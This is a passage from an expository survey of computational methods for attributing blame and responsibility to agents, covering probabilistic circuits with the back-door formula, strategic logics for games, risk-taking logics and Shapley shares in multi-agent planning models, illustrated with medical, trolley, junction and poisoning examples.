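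Suppose a doctor may order a scan, the scan may be positive, and a surgeon may operate. These three variables have eight combinations of values. A scan cannot be positive if nobody did it. If the hospital also never operates after a positive scan, five combinations remain.

The diagram divides the variables into two groups, here the scan and its result on one side and the operation on the other. It then lists cases for the first group that exclude each other and together cover every possibility, and records for each case what can still happen in the second group. In a larger diagram each group divides again in the same way, until only single variables are left. Finally, the program attaches probabilities, which it estimates from frequencies in the data:

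| Case | Probability of the case | Probability of an operation in that case |
|---|---|---|
| No scan | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Negative scan | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Positive scan | 0.3 | 0 |

The probability of an operation is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55. To find the probability of an operation given that there was a scan, the program sets the first case to zero, which leaves 0.45, and divides by the probability of a scan, 0.8, to get about 0.56.

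This is fast in large circuits because each multiplication joins two groups with no variable in common. To add up over all the values of both groups, one can add up over each group separately and then multiply:

Σₓ Σᵧ f(x) g(y) = (Σₓ f(x)) × (Σᵧ g(y))

With ten yes-or-no variables in each group, the left side has 1,048,576 terms, and the two sums on the right have 2,048 in total. Repeating the step at every multiplication leaves only sums over single variables, so the program visits each part of the circuit only once. Computing a marginal probability (the probability of some variables' values, whatever the others are) therefore takes time linear in the size of the circuit. So does computing a conditional probability, which is one marginal divided by another.

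The guarantee does not limit the size of the circuit, which may be very large because some distributions have no small circuit of this kind. It also covers only queries, not the search for a good circuit, which is approximate. Given constraints, Hammond and Belle's software compiles them into a diagram and estimates the probabilities. Without constraints, it first groups variables that are statistically related, then splits and copies parts of the diagram until the fit stops improving or it reaches a limit.

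### From the circuit to a degree of blame

The expert lists the variables and sorts them into context, decisions and outcomes. The expert also supplies any logical constraints and the number N, which sets the weight given to costs. The program learns the probabilities and, if the user does not provide them, the utilities.

This works only if all the causal models the agent considers possible have the same variables, though their equations may differ. A set of equations and a context together fix the value of every variable, so a probability distribution over equations and contexts determines an ordinary distribution over combinations of values, the kind a circuit stores.

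Blameworthiness also depends on the effects of interventions, but a distribution learned by observation describes only what tends to occur together. Suppose that cancer has spread in half of a hospital's cancer patients. Surgeons operate on 90 per cent of the patients whose cancer has not spread and 10 per cent of the others. After an operation, 90 per cent of patients whose cancer has not spread survive, compared with 30 per cent of those whose cancer has spread. Among all patients who have an operation, 84 per cent survive. But if the surgeons operated on everyone, only 60 per cent would survive.

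The second figure comes from the back-door formula, where do(a) stands for an intervention that makes the decision a:

P(φ | do(a)) = Σₓ P(φ | a, x) × P(x)

The sum runs over the possible backgrounds x, in this case whether the cancer has spread, and gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Every term on the right is an ordinary probability that the circuit can supply. The formula is correct if the background variables account for everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and if the decision does not affect them. (Pearl's back-door criterion states this precisely in terms of paths in a causal graph.)

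Hammond and Belle assume that the recorded context contains all the direct causes of the decision. They later widened the context to include earlier decisions and their outcomes, and treated later decisions as consequences, so the method can handle a short sequence of choices. The method fails if the context omits something relevant. For instance, if Alfred, in the umbrella example, decides partly by whether he can see his bus coming, and the bus also affects whether he is late, then a model without the bus will give a wrong assessment of him.

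The method also can't answer questions about some interventions. Suppose Alfred cycles, and we want to know whether wet clothes make him late. Going back for the umbrella affects both his clothes and his arrival time, so adjusting for the weather is not enough. The logical constraints don't help, because they don't specify which variable depends on which. "He takes the umbrella exactly when it rains" is the same constraint whether the umbrella depends on the rain or the rain depends on the umbrella, but we need to know which is true to predict the effect of an intervention.

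Utilities come from choices. The program assumes that the probability of a decision d in context x is proportional to its expected utility:

P(d | x) ∝ Σₒ U(o) × P(o | d, x)

It then fits non-negative utilities U(o) to the observed choices. The cost of an action is the negative of its expected utility under the intervention. No default is needed, because the degree of blame depends only on differences in cost.

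The rule assumes that people choose each option in proportion to its expected utility. This is a much stronger claim than the plausible one that people more often choose what they value more. If people always choose the slightly better of two options, the rule gives the other an expected utility of zero. Hammond and Belle later allowed other rules, including one close to the exponential rule that economists use for imperfectly rational choice, but their software kept the proportional one. Under any of these rules, the utilities reflect people's choices, including any prejudices that affected them.

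Blameworthiness depends on what the agent believed or ought to have believed, but probabilities learned from data reflect what happened to many people. These frequencies are a reasonable guide to what a well-informed doctor should expect, though they show little about what a particular doctor thought.

### Three experiments

Hammond and Belle tried the system on medical decisions, management decisions and trolley problems. They compared diagrams learned with constraints, diagrams learned without them, and sum-product networks, a more general kind of circuit without built-in constraints. The scores below are the average log probability that each model assigned to cases held back from training, so a score closer to zero is better. The number of nodes in each circuit is in brackets.

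| Data | Cases | Diagram with constraints | Diagram without constraints | Sum-product network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 100,000 | −2.06 (134) | −2.56 (436) | −3.16 (1,430) |
| Teamwork | 7,446 | −5.46 (370) | −5.56 (931) | −7.66 (3,550) |
| Trolley | 360 | −4.79 (368) | −6.53 (511) | −15.77 (3,207) |

Constraints made every diagram smaller and more accurate. The comparison with sum-product networks is less informative, because Hammond and Belle trained the networks with a software package's example settings. On the trolley data, a model that treated all 2²³ combinations of values as equally likely would have scored −15.94 (assuming natural logarithms), so the network had learned almost nothing.

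Hammond and Belle generated the synthetic lung cancer data from a published decision diagram. In it, doctors decide whether to do a CT scan and whether to do a mediastinoscopy, a riskier but more accurate examination of the chest, and then choose between surgery and radiation. The simulated doctors usually follow the recommended strategy. The learned model gave the correct decision the highest probability at every point, and it gave the highest utility to successful surgery on a patient whose cancer had not spread. It assigned no blame for a death during diagnosis to a doctor who skipped the mediastinoscopy, which is right, since the procedure can only add to that risk. The blame for relying on a single test that might lead to the wrong treatment was 0.013 for a CT scan and 0.000 for a mediastinoscopy.

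This was an easy test for the program because the simulated doctors chose more or less in line with the utilities it was meant to recover, and the constraints already fixed the treatment whenever there was a test result. The test results were also classified as context variables, even though whether there is a result depends on the decision to test. The back-door formula does not allow this, so it is hard to know what the blame scores for testing mean.

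The teamwork data come from more than 1,000 people who played a game in which they assigned tasks to virtual workers. After each of six levels, players ticked which of five strategies they had used (32 possible combinations) and reported how happy they were with the result. The game rated their work from 1 to 5 for timeliness and quality. The model reproduced how often players used each combination, with some noise for the rare ones.

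Here the reported happiness gave Hammond and Belle a separate measure of utility, and the proportionality assumption did badly. Players showed no clear tendency to use a strategy more often if it made them happier. The learned utilities almost exactly matched how often each rating occurred in the data, and the top rating for quality ranked only third. Hammond and Belle suggest that players may not have played enough to find the good strategies, may have misreported what they did, or may have had little influence on the result. They conclude that the data do not refute the assumption, which is fair, but the data do not support it either. No other experiment tested it against an independent measure taken from real people. The blame scores were tiny. For example, failing to spread tasks evenly had a blameworthiness of 0.002 for missing the top timeliness rating.

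Hammond and Belle ran their own survey for the trolley problems. Each scenario put two of six characters on the two tracks: one person, five people, 100 people, a pet, a best friend or the participant's family. Participants could do nothing, flip a switch (which worked with probability 0.6), push whoever was on the side track in front of the trolley (probability 0.8), or sacrifice themselves and save everyone else. There are 30 such scenarios, so 360 answers imply 12 participants.

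In every scenario, the model gave the highest probability to the action that most participants had chosen. The learned utilities closely matched how often each character survived, but survival rates follow from the same choices that the program used to infer the utilities, and Hammond and Belle admit that this favours their model. The constraints also explain much of the model's score, since a model that treated the 180 combinations they allow as equally likely would have scored −5.19, close to the −4.79 in the table.

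With five people on the main track and one on the side track, flipping the switch carries no blame for the five deaths when compared with doing nothing. When compared with all the alternatives, its blame is 0.307, because the participant could have saved everyone by jumping. In another case, 100 people are on the main track and the people on the side track may be the participant's family. As the probability that they are family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for killing the family by flipping the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554, and the blame for letting the 100 die by doing nothing falls from 0.153 to 0.110.

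The directions are sensible, but the first two numbers are too high. The switch works with probability 0.6, so flipping it raises the probability of the family's death by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. Blameworthiness can't exceed that rise. The program probably overestimated the switch's reliability because few participants flipped it towards their own family, whereas an expert could have entered the 0.6 directly.

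Hammond and Belle tested the system on queries whose answer should clearly be zero, or clearly larger than another, and checked that its output matched. None of the three experiments asked people to judge blame, and Hammond and Belle say that a proper measure of accuracy might require an extensive survey of human opinion.

### How long a blame query takes

Each probability takes linear time, but a blame query may need a great many of them. To compute δ, the program adds up terms over the values of the context, the other decisions and the outcomes. With |X|, |D| and |O| yes-or-no variables of these three kinds, the time is of the order of

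2^(|X| + |D| + |O|) × (|φ| + |P|)

where |φ| is the length of the formula for the bad outcome and |P| is the size of the circuit. This is exponential in the number of variables, even though the circuit is tractable in the technical sense.

In practice the program can skip every combination that the constraints rule out. The constraints left 52 of 2¹² combinations in the lung cancer model, 4,800 of 2²¹ in the teamwork model and 180 of 2²³ in the trolley model.

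These reductions are less impressive than they look. The teamwork model has 6 levels, 32 combinations of strategies and two five-point ratings, which gives 6 × 32 × 5 × 5 = 4,800 combinations. The larger figure arises only because the software represents a five-point rating as five yes-or-no variables, of which exactly one can be true. The reduction in the trolley model is real. With one character on each track and one action chosen, there would be 15,360 combinations if anyone could live or die independently of the action, and the rules about who survives reduce these to 180. Constraints therefore help a great deal when most combinations are impossible, but much less when many uncertain factors vary independently.

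The models are also limited in what they describe. Belle writes that the work on blame accounts for actors and their actions, but does not infer how those actions and effects came about or what role they play among several actors. Such a model could learn from data on many rivers how often the fish die when two factories dump. But it would still contain nothing about what one factory could guarantee regardless of what the other did, which determined who was responsible in the factory example.

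### Causal questions in learned circuits

The back-door formula uses causal knowledge that the expert supplies. Ideally, a program could read the causal structure off the learned circuit instead. Papantonis and Belle (2020), in *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models*, tried this with existing ways of turning circuits into causal graphs, with mostly negative results. For sum-product networks, the graph has arrows only from hidden variables to observed ones, so intervening on one observed variable never changes another. Probabilistic sentential decision diagrams did slightly better. Papantonis and Belle added a variable for each part of the diagram's logical formula, and intervening on these variables does have effects, but the effects only follow the logic of the formula.

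Other researchers include causal information from the start. *Interventional Sum-Product Networks* (2021) trains circuits directly on distributions that result from interventions, and a neural network sets the circuits' parameters. The method does not guarantee exact answers, and it requires all variables to be observed.

Darwiche (2022), in *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits*, compiles a known causal graph into a circuit before the equations are known, then learns the parameters from data. To intervene on a variable, the program fixes its value, sets to 1 the parameters that normally determine it, and evaluates the circuit, which takes linear time. The circuit can be exponentially smaller because the compiler uses the fact that each variable is a deterministic function of its causes, even when that function is unknown. In one family of graphs, with n causes of one kind, n of another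 and an effect for each pair drawn from the two kinds, standard methods take time exponential in n, while the size of the new circuit grows only with n².

A fast circuit doesn't remove the usual limits on causal inference. If a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, the data may not determine the effect of the action. Darwiche also leaves to future work counterfactual queries, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with treatment. We need such queries to judge that a particular omission caused a particular death, but not to compute the degree of blameworthiness.

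*Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) proves that, for circuits learned without a causal graph, computing the back-door sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. This is true even if the variables divide according to a fixed tree and the branches of each addition exclude one another, which are two of the main properties of Hammond and Belle's diagrams. The difficulty comes from the term P(φ | a, x), which is P(φ, a, x) / P(a, x). The circuit computes the denominator as a sum over branches, and since 1/(u + v) is not 1/u + 1/v, the program can't divide branch by branch.

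The problem disappears if the decision and the background together always leave at most one nonzero branch. Wang and Kwiatkowska show how to build circuits with this property, on which the back-door sum takes polynomial time. Blame depends on δ, which is the difference between two such sums. With the right circuit, a program should be able to compute δ without listing every context, at least when the bad outcome is simple.

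They tested the method on 1,000 samples from each of five standard networks, and compared it with estimating the probabilities by counting cases. With four background variables, counting was far more accurate. On one network its error was 0.014, while the circuit's was 0.269. With 202 background variables, the circuit had an error of 0.038 and counting had 0.098. The circuit's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of background variables. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for circuits with suitable structure, the back-door sum can be computed in time proportional to the size of the circuit, rather than to the square of its size as in earlier methods.

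Such structure limits what a circuit can represent. Suppose a program needs fast answers to two questions, and each requires a different set of variables to pick out a single branch. Wang and Kwiatkowska prove that if neither set contains the other, and the variables they share are not enough by themselves, then the circuit must assign zero probability to some combinations of values, even if those combinations can happen. This could be a serious problem for groups, because two agents who acted on different information would need different background variables. A single circuit might then be unable to give fast answers about both agents without assigning zero probability to some real possibilities.

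Belle sees a possible way forward in richer languages that programs can already compile into circuits, including some that combine logical rules with probabilities. Nobody has a general method for recovering general rules from a learned circuit. In the meantime, he suggests that experts write the general rules, programs learn the detailed patterns from data, and a compiler combines the two into one circuit.

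## The case for logics of strategy in finite games

A finite game represents what each agent could have brought about or prevented, which the learned circuits leave out. It lists the agents, the actions open to each at each point, and the result of every combination of actions, so a program can search the combinations to check whether an agent or group could have guaranteed an outcome. Researchers in this tradition write such claims in logics of strategy, formal languages with symbols for what a coalition can bring about. The basic versions need no probabilities or utilities.

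### Games with a single round

In the simplest games, everyone acts once, at the same moment. Suppose three people push a car off a cliff, and two are enough to move it. None of them could have saved the car by stopping, and none could have pushed it over alone. In 2012 the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed a test for such cases, which Parker, Grandi and Lorini apply to this example in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*. An agent contributes to an outcome if the agent belongs to a set of agents whose actions were enough to guarantee it, but would not have been enough without that agent's. Any two of the pushers form such a set, so all three contributed. Beckers's preferred definition of a cause has much the same form. For Braham and van Hees, contributing is only one condition of moral responsibility.

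*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) defines a coalition as blamable for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the coalition had a joint action that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. In one of the paper's examples, a man leaves a gun where a four-year-old can reach it, and the child shoots and kills a cousin. The man is blamable because locking the gun away would have prevented the death, even though leaving it out did not make the death certain. In the cliff example, each pair of pushers is blamable, but no individual is.

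Naumov and Tao give a complete set of axioms for this notion, and two of them show how much it leaves out. First, if a coalition is blamable for an outcome in one play of the game, it is blamable in every play where the outcome occurs. Blame therefore depends only on the coalition's powers and the outcome, not on anything else its members did. Second, if a coalition is blamable, so is every larger coalition that contains it. If a driver alone could have prevented a crash, the driver and the rest of the town are blamable together. Naumov and Tao think this fits ordinary English, in which people blame millennials for the decline of American cheese without implying that no millennial likes it. Most other researchers add a minimality condition, under which a group is blamable only if no smaller group inside it had the same power.

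The definition also leaves out what people knew. Suppose a truck with failed brakes approaches a junction. A car driver can avoid it either by speeding up or by slowing down, depending on the truck's speed, which she can't judge. She slows down, and they collide. Speeding up would have prevented the collision, but Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, doubt that a court would find her responsible. They therefore require that the coalition knew how to prevent the outcome, meaning that a single joint action would have worked in every starting situation the coalition could not tell apart from the real one. Neither of the driver's options works at both speeds, so she is not blamable. A self-driving car that had received the truck's speed by radio would be blamable for the same choice.

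Naumov and Tao pool the knowledge of a group's members. Suppose a passenger knew the truck's speed but kept quiet. The driver and passenger together knew how to avoid the collision, so the pair is blamable, although the driver did not know what to do and the passenger could not do it. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, consider pooled knowledge too weak a basis for blame. They require every member to know that the joint action would work, so the pair is not blamable. The passenger's silence seems to be what is wrong here, but neither rule identifies it. To represent it, the game must include speaking as an action and therefore have at least two steps.

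### Ensuring, allowing and contributing

Parker and colleagues define three kinds of responsibility for games with several steps. Each agent has a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions. Suppose everyone has carried out a plan and some outcome has occurred.

- An agent is actively responsible if its plan guaranteed the outcome whatever the others did, and some combination of plans would have avoided the outcome.
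- An agent is passively responsible if, with everyone else's plans held fixed, a different plan of its own would have avoided the outcome.
- An agent is contributively responsible if its plan passes Braham and van Hees's test.

The requirement that the outcome was avoidable means that nobody is actively responsible for the sunrise.

Their main example has two cars at a junction and two time steps. At each step, a car either moves or waits. A car that enters the junction alone gets across. If both enter at the same step, they collide and neither gets across. Each car in effect has three plans: go now, go later or stay.

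| | Car 2 goes now | Car 2 goes later | Car 2 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 goes now | collision | both cross | only car 1 crosses |
| Car 1 goes later | both cross | collision | only car 1 crosses |
| Car 1 stays | only car 2 crosses | only car 2 crosses | nobody crosses |

Suppose both cars go now. Neither is actively responsible for the collision, because neither plan would have caused one if the other car had waited. Both are passively responsible, because either could have prevented the collision by waiting. Both are also contributively responsible, because the two plans together guaranteed the collision and neither did so alone.

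Now suppose both cars stay, and consider the outcome that at least one car fails to cross. Car 1 is actively responsible, because staying guaranteed this outcome. But it is not passively responsible, because car 2 also stayed, so car 1 could not have prevented the outcome. Car 1 is also contributively responsible, as a set with one member. An agent can be contributively responsible without being actively or passively responsible only when there are at least three agents, as at the cliff.

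Parker and colleagues close the responsibility gap by proving that whenever an avoidable outcome occurs, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. In the two-factory example, each factory that dumps a lethal load contributes to the death of the fish and is also actively responsible for it.

The definitions so far attribute responsibility after the event, when everyone's plans are known. An agent choosing a plan needs to anticipate responsibility. It anticipates a kind of responsibility if it would be responsible in that way for some starting state it considers possible and some set of plans for the others. In the example, car 1 does not know whether car 2 has already crossed. If car 1 goes now, it anticipates passive responsibility for a collision, because car 2 may still be there and may also go now. Going later carries the same risk, and only staying avoids it.

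Agents that cannot communicate can coordinate by avoiding anticipated responsibility. Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent chooses a plan under which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for a bad outcome, the outcome will not happen unless it was unavoidable. The result holds for a junction with any number of cars, but there the cars avoid the bad outcome by never moving, and a car that stays still anticipates active responsibility for failing to cross.

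An agent therefore needs a way to compare outcomes. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) lets the agent rank its values by priority, so that a lower value matters only when the higher ones are tied. But without probabilities, a car that puts safety first has to treat a remote possibility of collision the same as a likely one.

### Strategies and excuses

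A plan fixed in advance is a poor model of an agent that can react to what it sees. In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) instead give strategies to an agent and an environment that respond to each other. They describe outcomes in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), a language for histories that end. The basic operators of this logic mean "at the next step" and "until", and one can build "eventually" and "always" from them. An outcome can therefore be a pattern in the whole history or a fact about its last state.

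In their example, a robot looks after a plant for a day. It can water the plant in the morning, in the evening, both or neither, and it may rain at either time. Suppose the plant should get water exactly once. The robot waters it in the morning, and then it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the failure because, given the rain, not watering the plant would have avoided it, even though the robot could not have known that it would rain.

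De Giacomo and colleagues deal with this by defining inexcusable passive responsibility. An agent has no excuse if it could have avoided the outcome with a strategy that dominates its own, meaning one that avoids the outcome whenever its own would. The robot has an excuse, because doing nothing would have failed on a dry day. If the plant instead needed water at least once, and the robot did nothing on a dry day, it would have no excuse, because watering works in any weather.

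They prove that an agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility by following a best-effort strategy, which is one that no other strategy strictly improves on. Every agent has at least one such strategy. This guarantee is attractive, but whether an agent has an excuse depends heavily on how one states the outcome. If the outcome is a collision, a car that goes at the junction and collides has no excuse, because staying was certain to avoid it. But if the outcome is failing to cross safely, neither going now nor going later dominates the other, so the same car has an excuse.

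Strategies are also harder to observe than plans. The history of a day shows when it rained, but not what the environment would have done if the robot had acted differently. In general, many environment strategies fit the same history. De Giacomo and colleagues hold the agent responsible if at least one of these strategies would make it responsible, which is a low standard of proof. Parker and colleagues (2024) define attribution for cases where everyone's strategy is known, and concede that this is a very strong requirement, particularly when some agents are human.

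### Working backwards through a game tree

Shi avoids unobservable strategies by asking only what each agent could have guaranteed at the points that the game actually passed through. In the Montana clemency procedure, if the Board refuses clemency, the Governor never gets to choose. He may have planned to refuse as well, but holding him responsible for that plan would mean accusing him of what Shi calls "thoughtcrime".

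A program finds these points by working backwards from the end. To find where the Governor can guarantee the prisoner's release, it starts by marking every final outcome in which the prisoner goes free. It then marks a point where the Governor chooses if at least one of his options leads to a marked point, and a point where someone else chooses only if all the options do. The Governor's decision is marked because he can grant clemency, but the Board's is not, because it can refuse to recommend it. The Governor could therefore guarantee release only after the Board had recommended it. The running time is proportional to the number of points in the tree times the length of the formula.

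With two agents who see each other's moves, Shi proves that there is never a gap. For any avoidable outcome, some agent either could have prevented it or is responsible for seeing to it. With three agents a gap can occur. In December 2014 Montana's legislators introduced a bill to let the Governor grant clemency without the Board. Suppose that the Legislature had rejected the bill and the Board had then refused clemency. On Shi's definitions, nobody would have been responsible for the prisoner staying in prison, although the Legislature and the Board would both have been responsible for the gap. (In fact the state's House approved the bill, and the Governor freed the prisoner in November 2015.)

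Under Shi's definition, the Board would not have been responsible for a refusal that settled the matter, which is hard to accept. Shi requires an agent to have had the power to guarantee the outcome from the start, and at the start the Legislature could still have taken away the Board's veto. If the modeller starts the game one move later, the Board is responsible. The answer therefore depends on where the modeller starts the game, and the definitions give no guidance on that choice.

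### Groups with imperfect information

In many games, agents also act without seeing what others have done. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which four leaders visit a king. N has 1 gram of poison and E has 3 grams, while W has 3 grams of an antidote and S has 5 grams. One gram of either substance cancels one gram of the other, but 4 grams of either one left over is fatal. N and E have access to the king's wine first, then W and S, and none of them knows what the others do. All four add everything they have to the wine. The 4 grams of poison cancel 4 of the 8 grams of antidote, and the remaining 4 grams of antidote kill the king.

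None of the four could have guaranteed the king's survival alone. Yazdanpanah and colleagues hold a group responsible if it could have guaranteed this at some point in the history and no smaller group inside it could. There are four such groups:

| Group | What its members could have done | Most that could be left over |
|---|---|---|
| N and S | both hold back | 3 grams |
| E and S | both hold back | 3 grams |
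| W and S | W drops the pill, S holds back | 3 grams |
| N, E and W | E drops the pill, N and W hold back | 3 grams |

They allow only uniform strategies, in which an agent does the same thing in all situations it cannot tell apart. This is a weaker demand than knowing how to prevent the outcome, because the strategy must succeed from the state the group was really in, but not from the other states the group considered possible. By this standard, the driver who met the truck would be responsible, because speeding up would have worked and she could have done it without knowing the truck's speed. The difference does not affect the king's case, where each group's strategy works whatever the others do.

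Strategic definitions are often criticized for giving only yes-or-no answers. Yazdanpanah and colleagues respond with the Shapley value. They give a coalition the value 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise. When the four leaders enter a room in random order, S completes a responsible group by entering second or third, which happens half of the time, so S gets a share of 1/2. The others get 1/6 each. The shares measure how often an agent's cooperation was needed, and they don't track the doses closely, since N's single gram counts for as much as E's three.

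This kind of number has a serious weakness. Suppose a man pushes a child into a lake, and 50 strong swimmers watch the child drown. The man could have prevented the death by not pushing, and each swimmer could have prevented it by a rescue. Each of the 51 is a minimal group and gets a share of 1/51, so the man counts as no more responsible than any swimmer. Requiring groups to be minimal doesn't help, because each person could have saved the child alone.

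Causal models can separate some cases that look the same in a game. When Suzy and Billy both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, Yazdanpanah and colleagues give each child a share of 1/2, which they find intuitive because both had the same options. In a causal model that includes the hits, only Suzy's throw is a cause. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) reports that Baier, Funke and Majumdar also assign 1/2 to each child. They show how to translate a causal model into a game tree so that one of their kinds of responsibility matches the simple counterfactual test for causation, but that test fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause.

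It seems right to reply that these shares measure power over the outcome, and that a further theory should determine who had a duty to use that power. The man by the lake broke a strict duty not to push, while the swimmers had at most a duty to help. But then the game supplies only part of a model of moral responsibility, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues leave obligations to future work.

### Responsibility for taking risks

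None of these definitions works well when agents can change only the probability of harm. Gladyshev and colleagues describe a medical adviser whose patient has a 60 per cent chance of dying if untreated. Treatments A, B and C reduce this to 55, 30 and 10 per cent. If the adviser chooses A and the patient dies, the adviser is not responsible in the usual strategic sense, because no treatment could have guaranteed survival. If the patient lives, there is no bad outcome to be responsible for. Yet choosing A was plainly wrong either way. The law already punishes some risk-taking whether or not harm follows, as in the offences of reckless driving and leaving a gun within a child's reach.

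Their logic has four kinds of operator. One states that the probability of an event is at least some number. [δ]φ means that φ is true after every way in which the action δ can turn out. Yφ means that φ was true one step ago, and Kᵢφ means that agent i knows φ. By combining them, one can say that agent i failed to keep the risk of φ as low as possible:

∃r [ Pr(φ) ≥ r ∧ Y ∃δ Kᵢ [δ] (Pr(φ) < r) ]

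In words, the risk is now at least r, and one step ago there was an action that agent i knew would bring it below r. For a group, every member must have known this, and there must have been no smaller group that could do the same.

Always requiring the safest option would be too strict. A self-driving car on a motorway has an accident risk of 0.001 per cent if it keeps its speed, 0.005 per cent if it speeds up, and zero if it stops in a car park. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore also define responsibility for raising the risk above its earlier level.

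| Choice | Risk | Responsible for harm that occurs | Responsible for not minimising the risk | Responsible for raising the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | no | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 30% | no | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 10% | no | no | no |
| Keep speed | 0.001% | yes | yes | no |
| Speed up | 0.005% | yes | yes | yes |
| Stop | 0% | no harm occurs | no | no |

Neither notion of risk gives sensible answers in both examples. The car should be free to keep its speed, which favours the notion of raising the risk, but that notion also excuses an adviser who prescribes treatment A. Gladyshev and colleagues accept that different settings need different definitions. They regard their main contribution as the logic, which can express any of these definitions. They also show how to express a fixed threshold for acceptable risk, or a tolerance for small increases.

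Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness formula already left out whether the harm occurred, and it distinguishes more finely between actions here. Compared with treatment C, the drop in probability δ is 0.45 for treatment A and 0.20 for treatment B, while the logic gives the same verdict on both. The formula also includes the cost to a car of continuing to stop. In the logic, the modeller has to handle cost indirectly, by choosing a definition that does not require the safest option.

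In return, the logic has axioms that Gladyshev and colleagues prove complete, so one can derive every formula that is true in all its models. They also prove that satisfiability is decidable, so a program can always determine whether some model makes a given formula true. A designer could then check whether a proposed set of rules about risk is consistent before building anything. But the proof only limits the search to a finite number of models, and that number may be enormous, so it does not provide a practical method.

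These results require probabilities to come from a fixed finite list, so that "for some r" can be written as a long chain of alternatives. Gladyshev and colleagues compare this list to the categories on medicine leaflets, such as "fewer than 1 in 1000". The results also require formulas to look back only a fixed number of steps. A formula can express that there was a chance to reduce the risk two steps ago, but not that there was such a chance at some time in the past.

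### What "efficient" means

Gladyshev and colleagues also describe their model checking as efficient, because its running time is at most proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. The model is the complete tree, with every state written out. If two agents each have two actions at every step, and each combination of actions has two possible results, every state has eight successors, so after ten steps there are 8¹⁰ final states, more than a billion. Someone has to produce this tree before the check can run, and the check then takes time proportional to the number of final states.

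The formula can also be long. Written out in full for a group, it must include a clause for each smaller group within it, stating that the smaller group could not have reduced the risk. A group of 20 contains more than a million smaller groups. Shi's method is fast in the same sense, since its running time also depends on the number of points in a tree that the modeller has already supplied.

Parker and colleagues describe each action by the conditions under which it makes a fact true or false, so they don't have to write out the tree. Suppose there are ten agents with two actions each, and 20 yes-or-no facts. A table of the result of every combination of actions in every state would have 2³⁰ entries, again more than a billion. Their description needs 800 conditions, many of which may be trivial. They prove that this kind of description can represent everything such a table can and is never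 much larger.

The difficulty then moves from describing the problem to computing the answer. Deciding whether an agent is passively responsible becomes NP-complete, or as hard as any problem in NP. This is no worse than ordinary planning for a single agent, so Parker and colleagues propose to use existing planning software. To check whether car 1 anticipates passive responsibility for a collision, the planner runs two copies of the junction side by side. Car 1 follows its intended plan in the first copy and may do something else in the second, while the other car must act in the same way in both. If the planner can find plans that lead to a collision in the first copy but not in the second, then car 1 anticipates passive responsibility. Parker and colleagues give sample code for such checks but leave a full implementation to future work.

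The shorter description must still include every agent, action and relevant fact in advance. If a pedestrian steps into the junction, somebody must add her to the model and work out how her actions affect both cars before the definitions can apply to her.

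## The case for probabilistic models with approximate answers

Definitions based on guarantees work badly when agents, like the medical adviser, can change only the probability of harm. Models used in planning for teams of robots, vehicles or programs offer an alternative. They already give a probability for each result of each joint action, so one can use them to measure how far an agent's behaviour raised the risk of harm or lowered what the team could expect to achieve. Responsibility then comes in degrees, and if the exact degree would take too long to compute, a program can estimate it, as planning programs do with other hard problems.

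### Two planning models

A multi-agent Markov decision process consists of states, agents, the actions open to each agent, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and everyone's actions. It also has a reward for each step, which the whole team shares. The agents' strategies together determine the team's expected return:

J = expected value of (R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …)

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

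This model assumes that everyone sees the state. In a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, each agent receives only its own observations and uses them to update an information state, a record of what it bases its decisions on. Such an agent could be a card player who sees only her own hand and the cards on the table, or a traffic light that senses only its own junction. Finding the best joint strategy in such a model is NEXP-hard, but attributing responsibility starts from strategies that the agents already have.

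### Shares of an avoidable risk

Mu and Najib use a variant of the fully observed model in which each agent has its own rewards. In their example, two cars are on snow, and braking fails with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. The Shapley shares for not braking were 0.64 and 0.24, which add up to the avoidable part of the risk.

Degrees of responsibility matter more when the drivers behave randomly. Suppose each driver brakes with probability 0.5. The crash then has probability 0.48, and no coalition's strategies make it certain. Nobody is responsible under Mu and Najib's yes-or-no definition, which adapts Braham and van Hees's test to strategies. The Shapley shares are 0.28 and 0.08, which add up to 0.36, the avoidable part of the crash probability.

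These numbers depend on the assumption that agents outside the coalition do whatever makes the harm least likely. If both drivers brake and crash anyway, every coalition has the value 0.12 and neither driver bears any responsibility, which seems right because the crash was bad luck. If the second car's brakes were certain to work, the shares for not braking would change from 0.64 and 0.24 to 0.4 and 0.6, so the driver with the better brakes would be more responsible. If one assumed instead that outsiders do whatever makes the harm most likely, every coalition in the original example would have the value 1 and both shares would be 0.

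The assumption overstates what groups can do, because it treats the outsiders as able to coordinate perfectly and without effort. Under this assumption, the 100 fishermen in the example share responsibility for the whole loss of the fish equally, even if no two of them speak the same language. Friedenberg and Halpern would assign the group little blame in that case. Mu and Najib's measure also does not depend on what the drivers believed about each other or the road.

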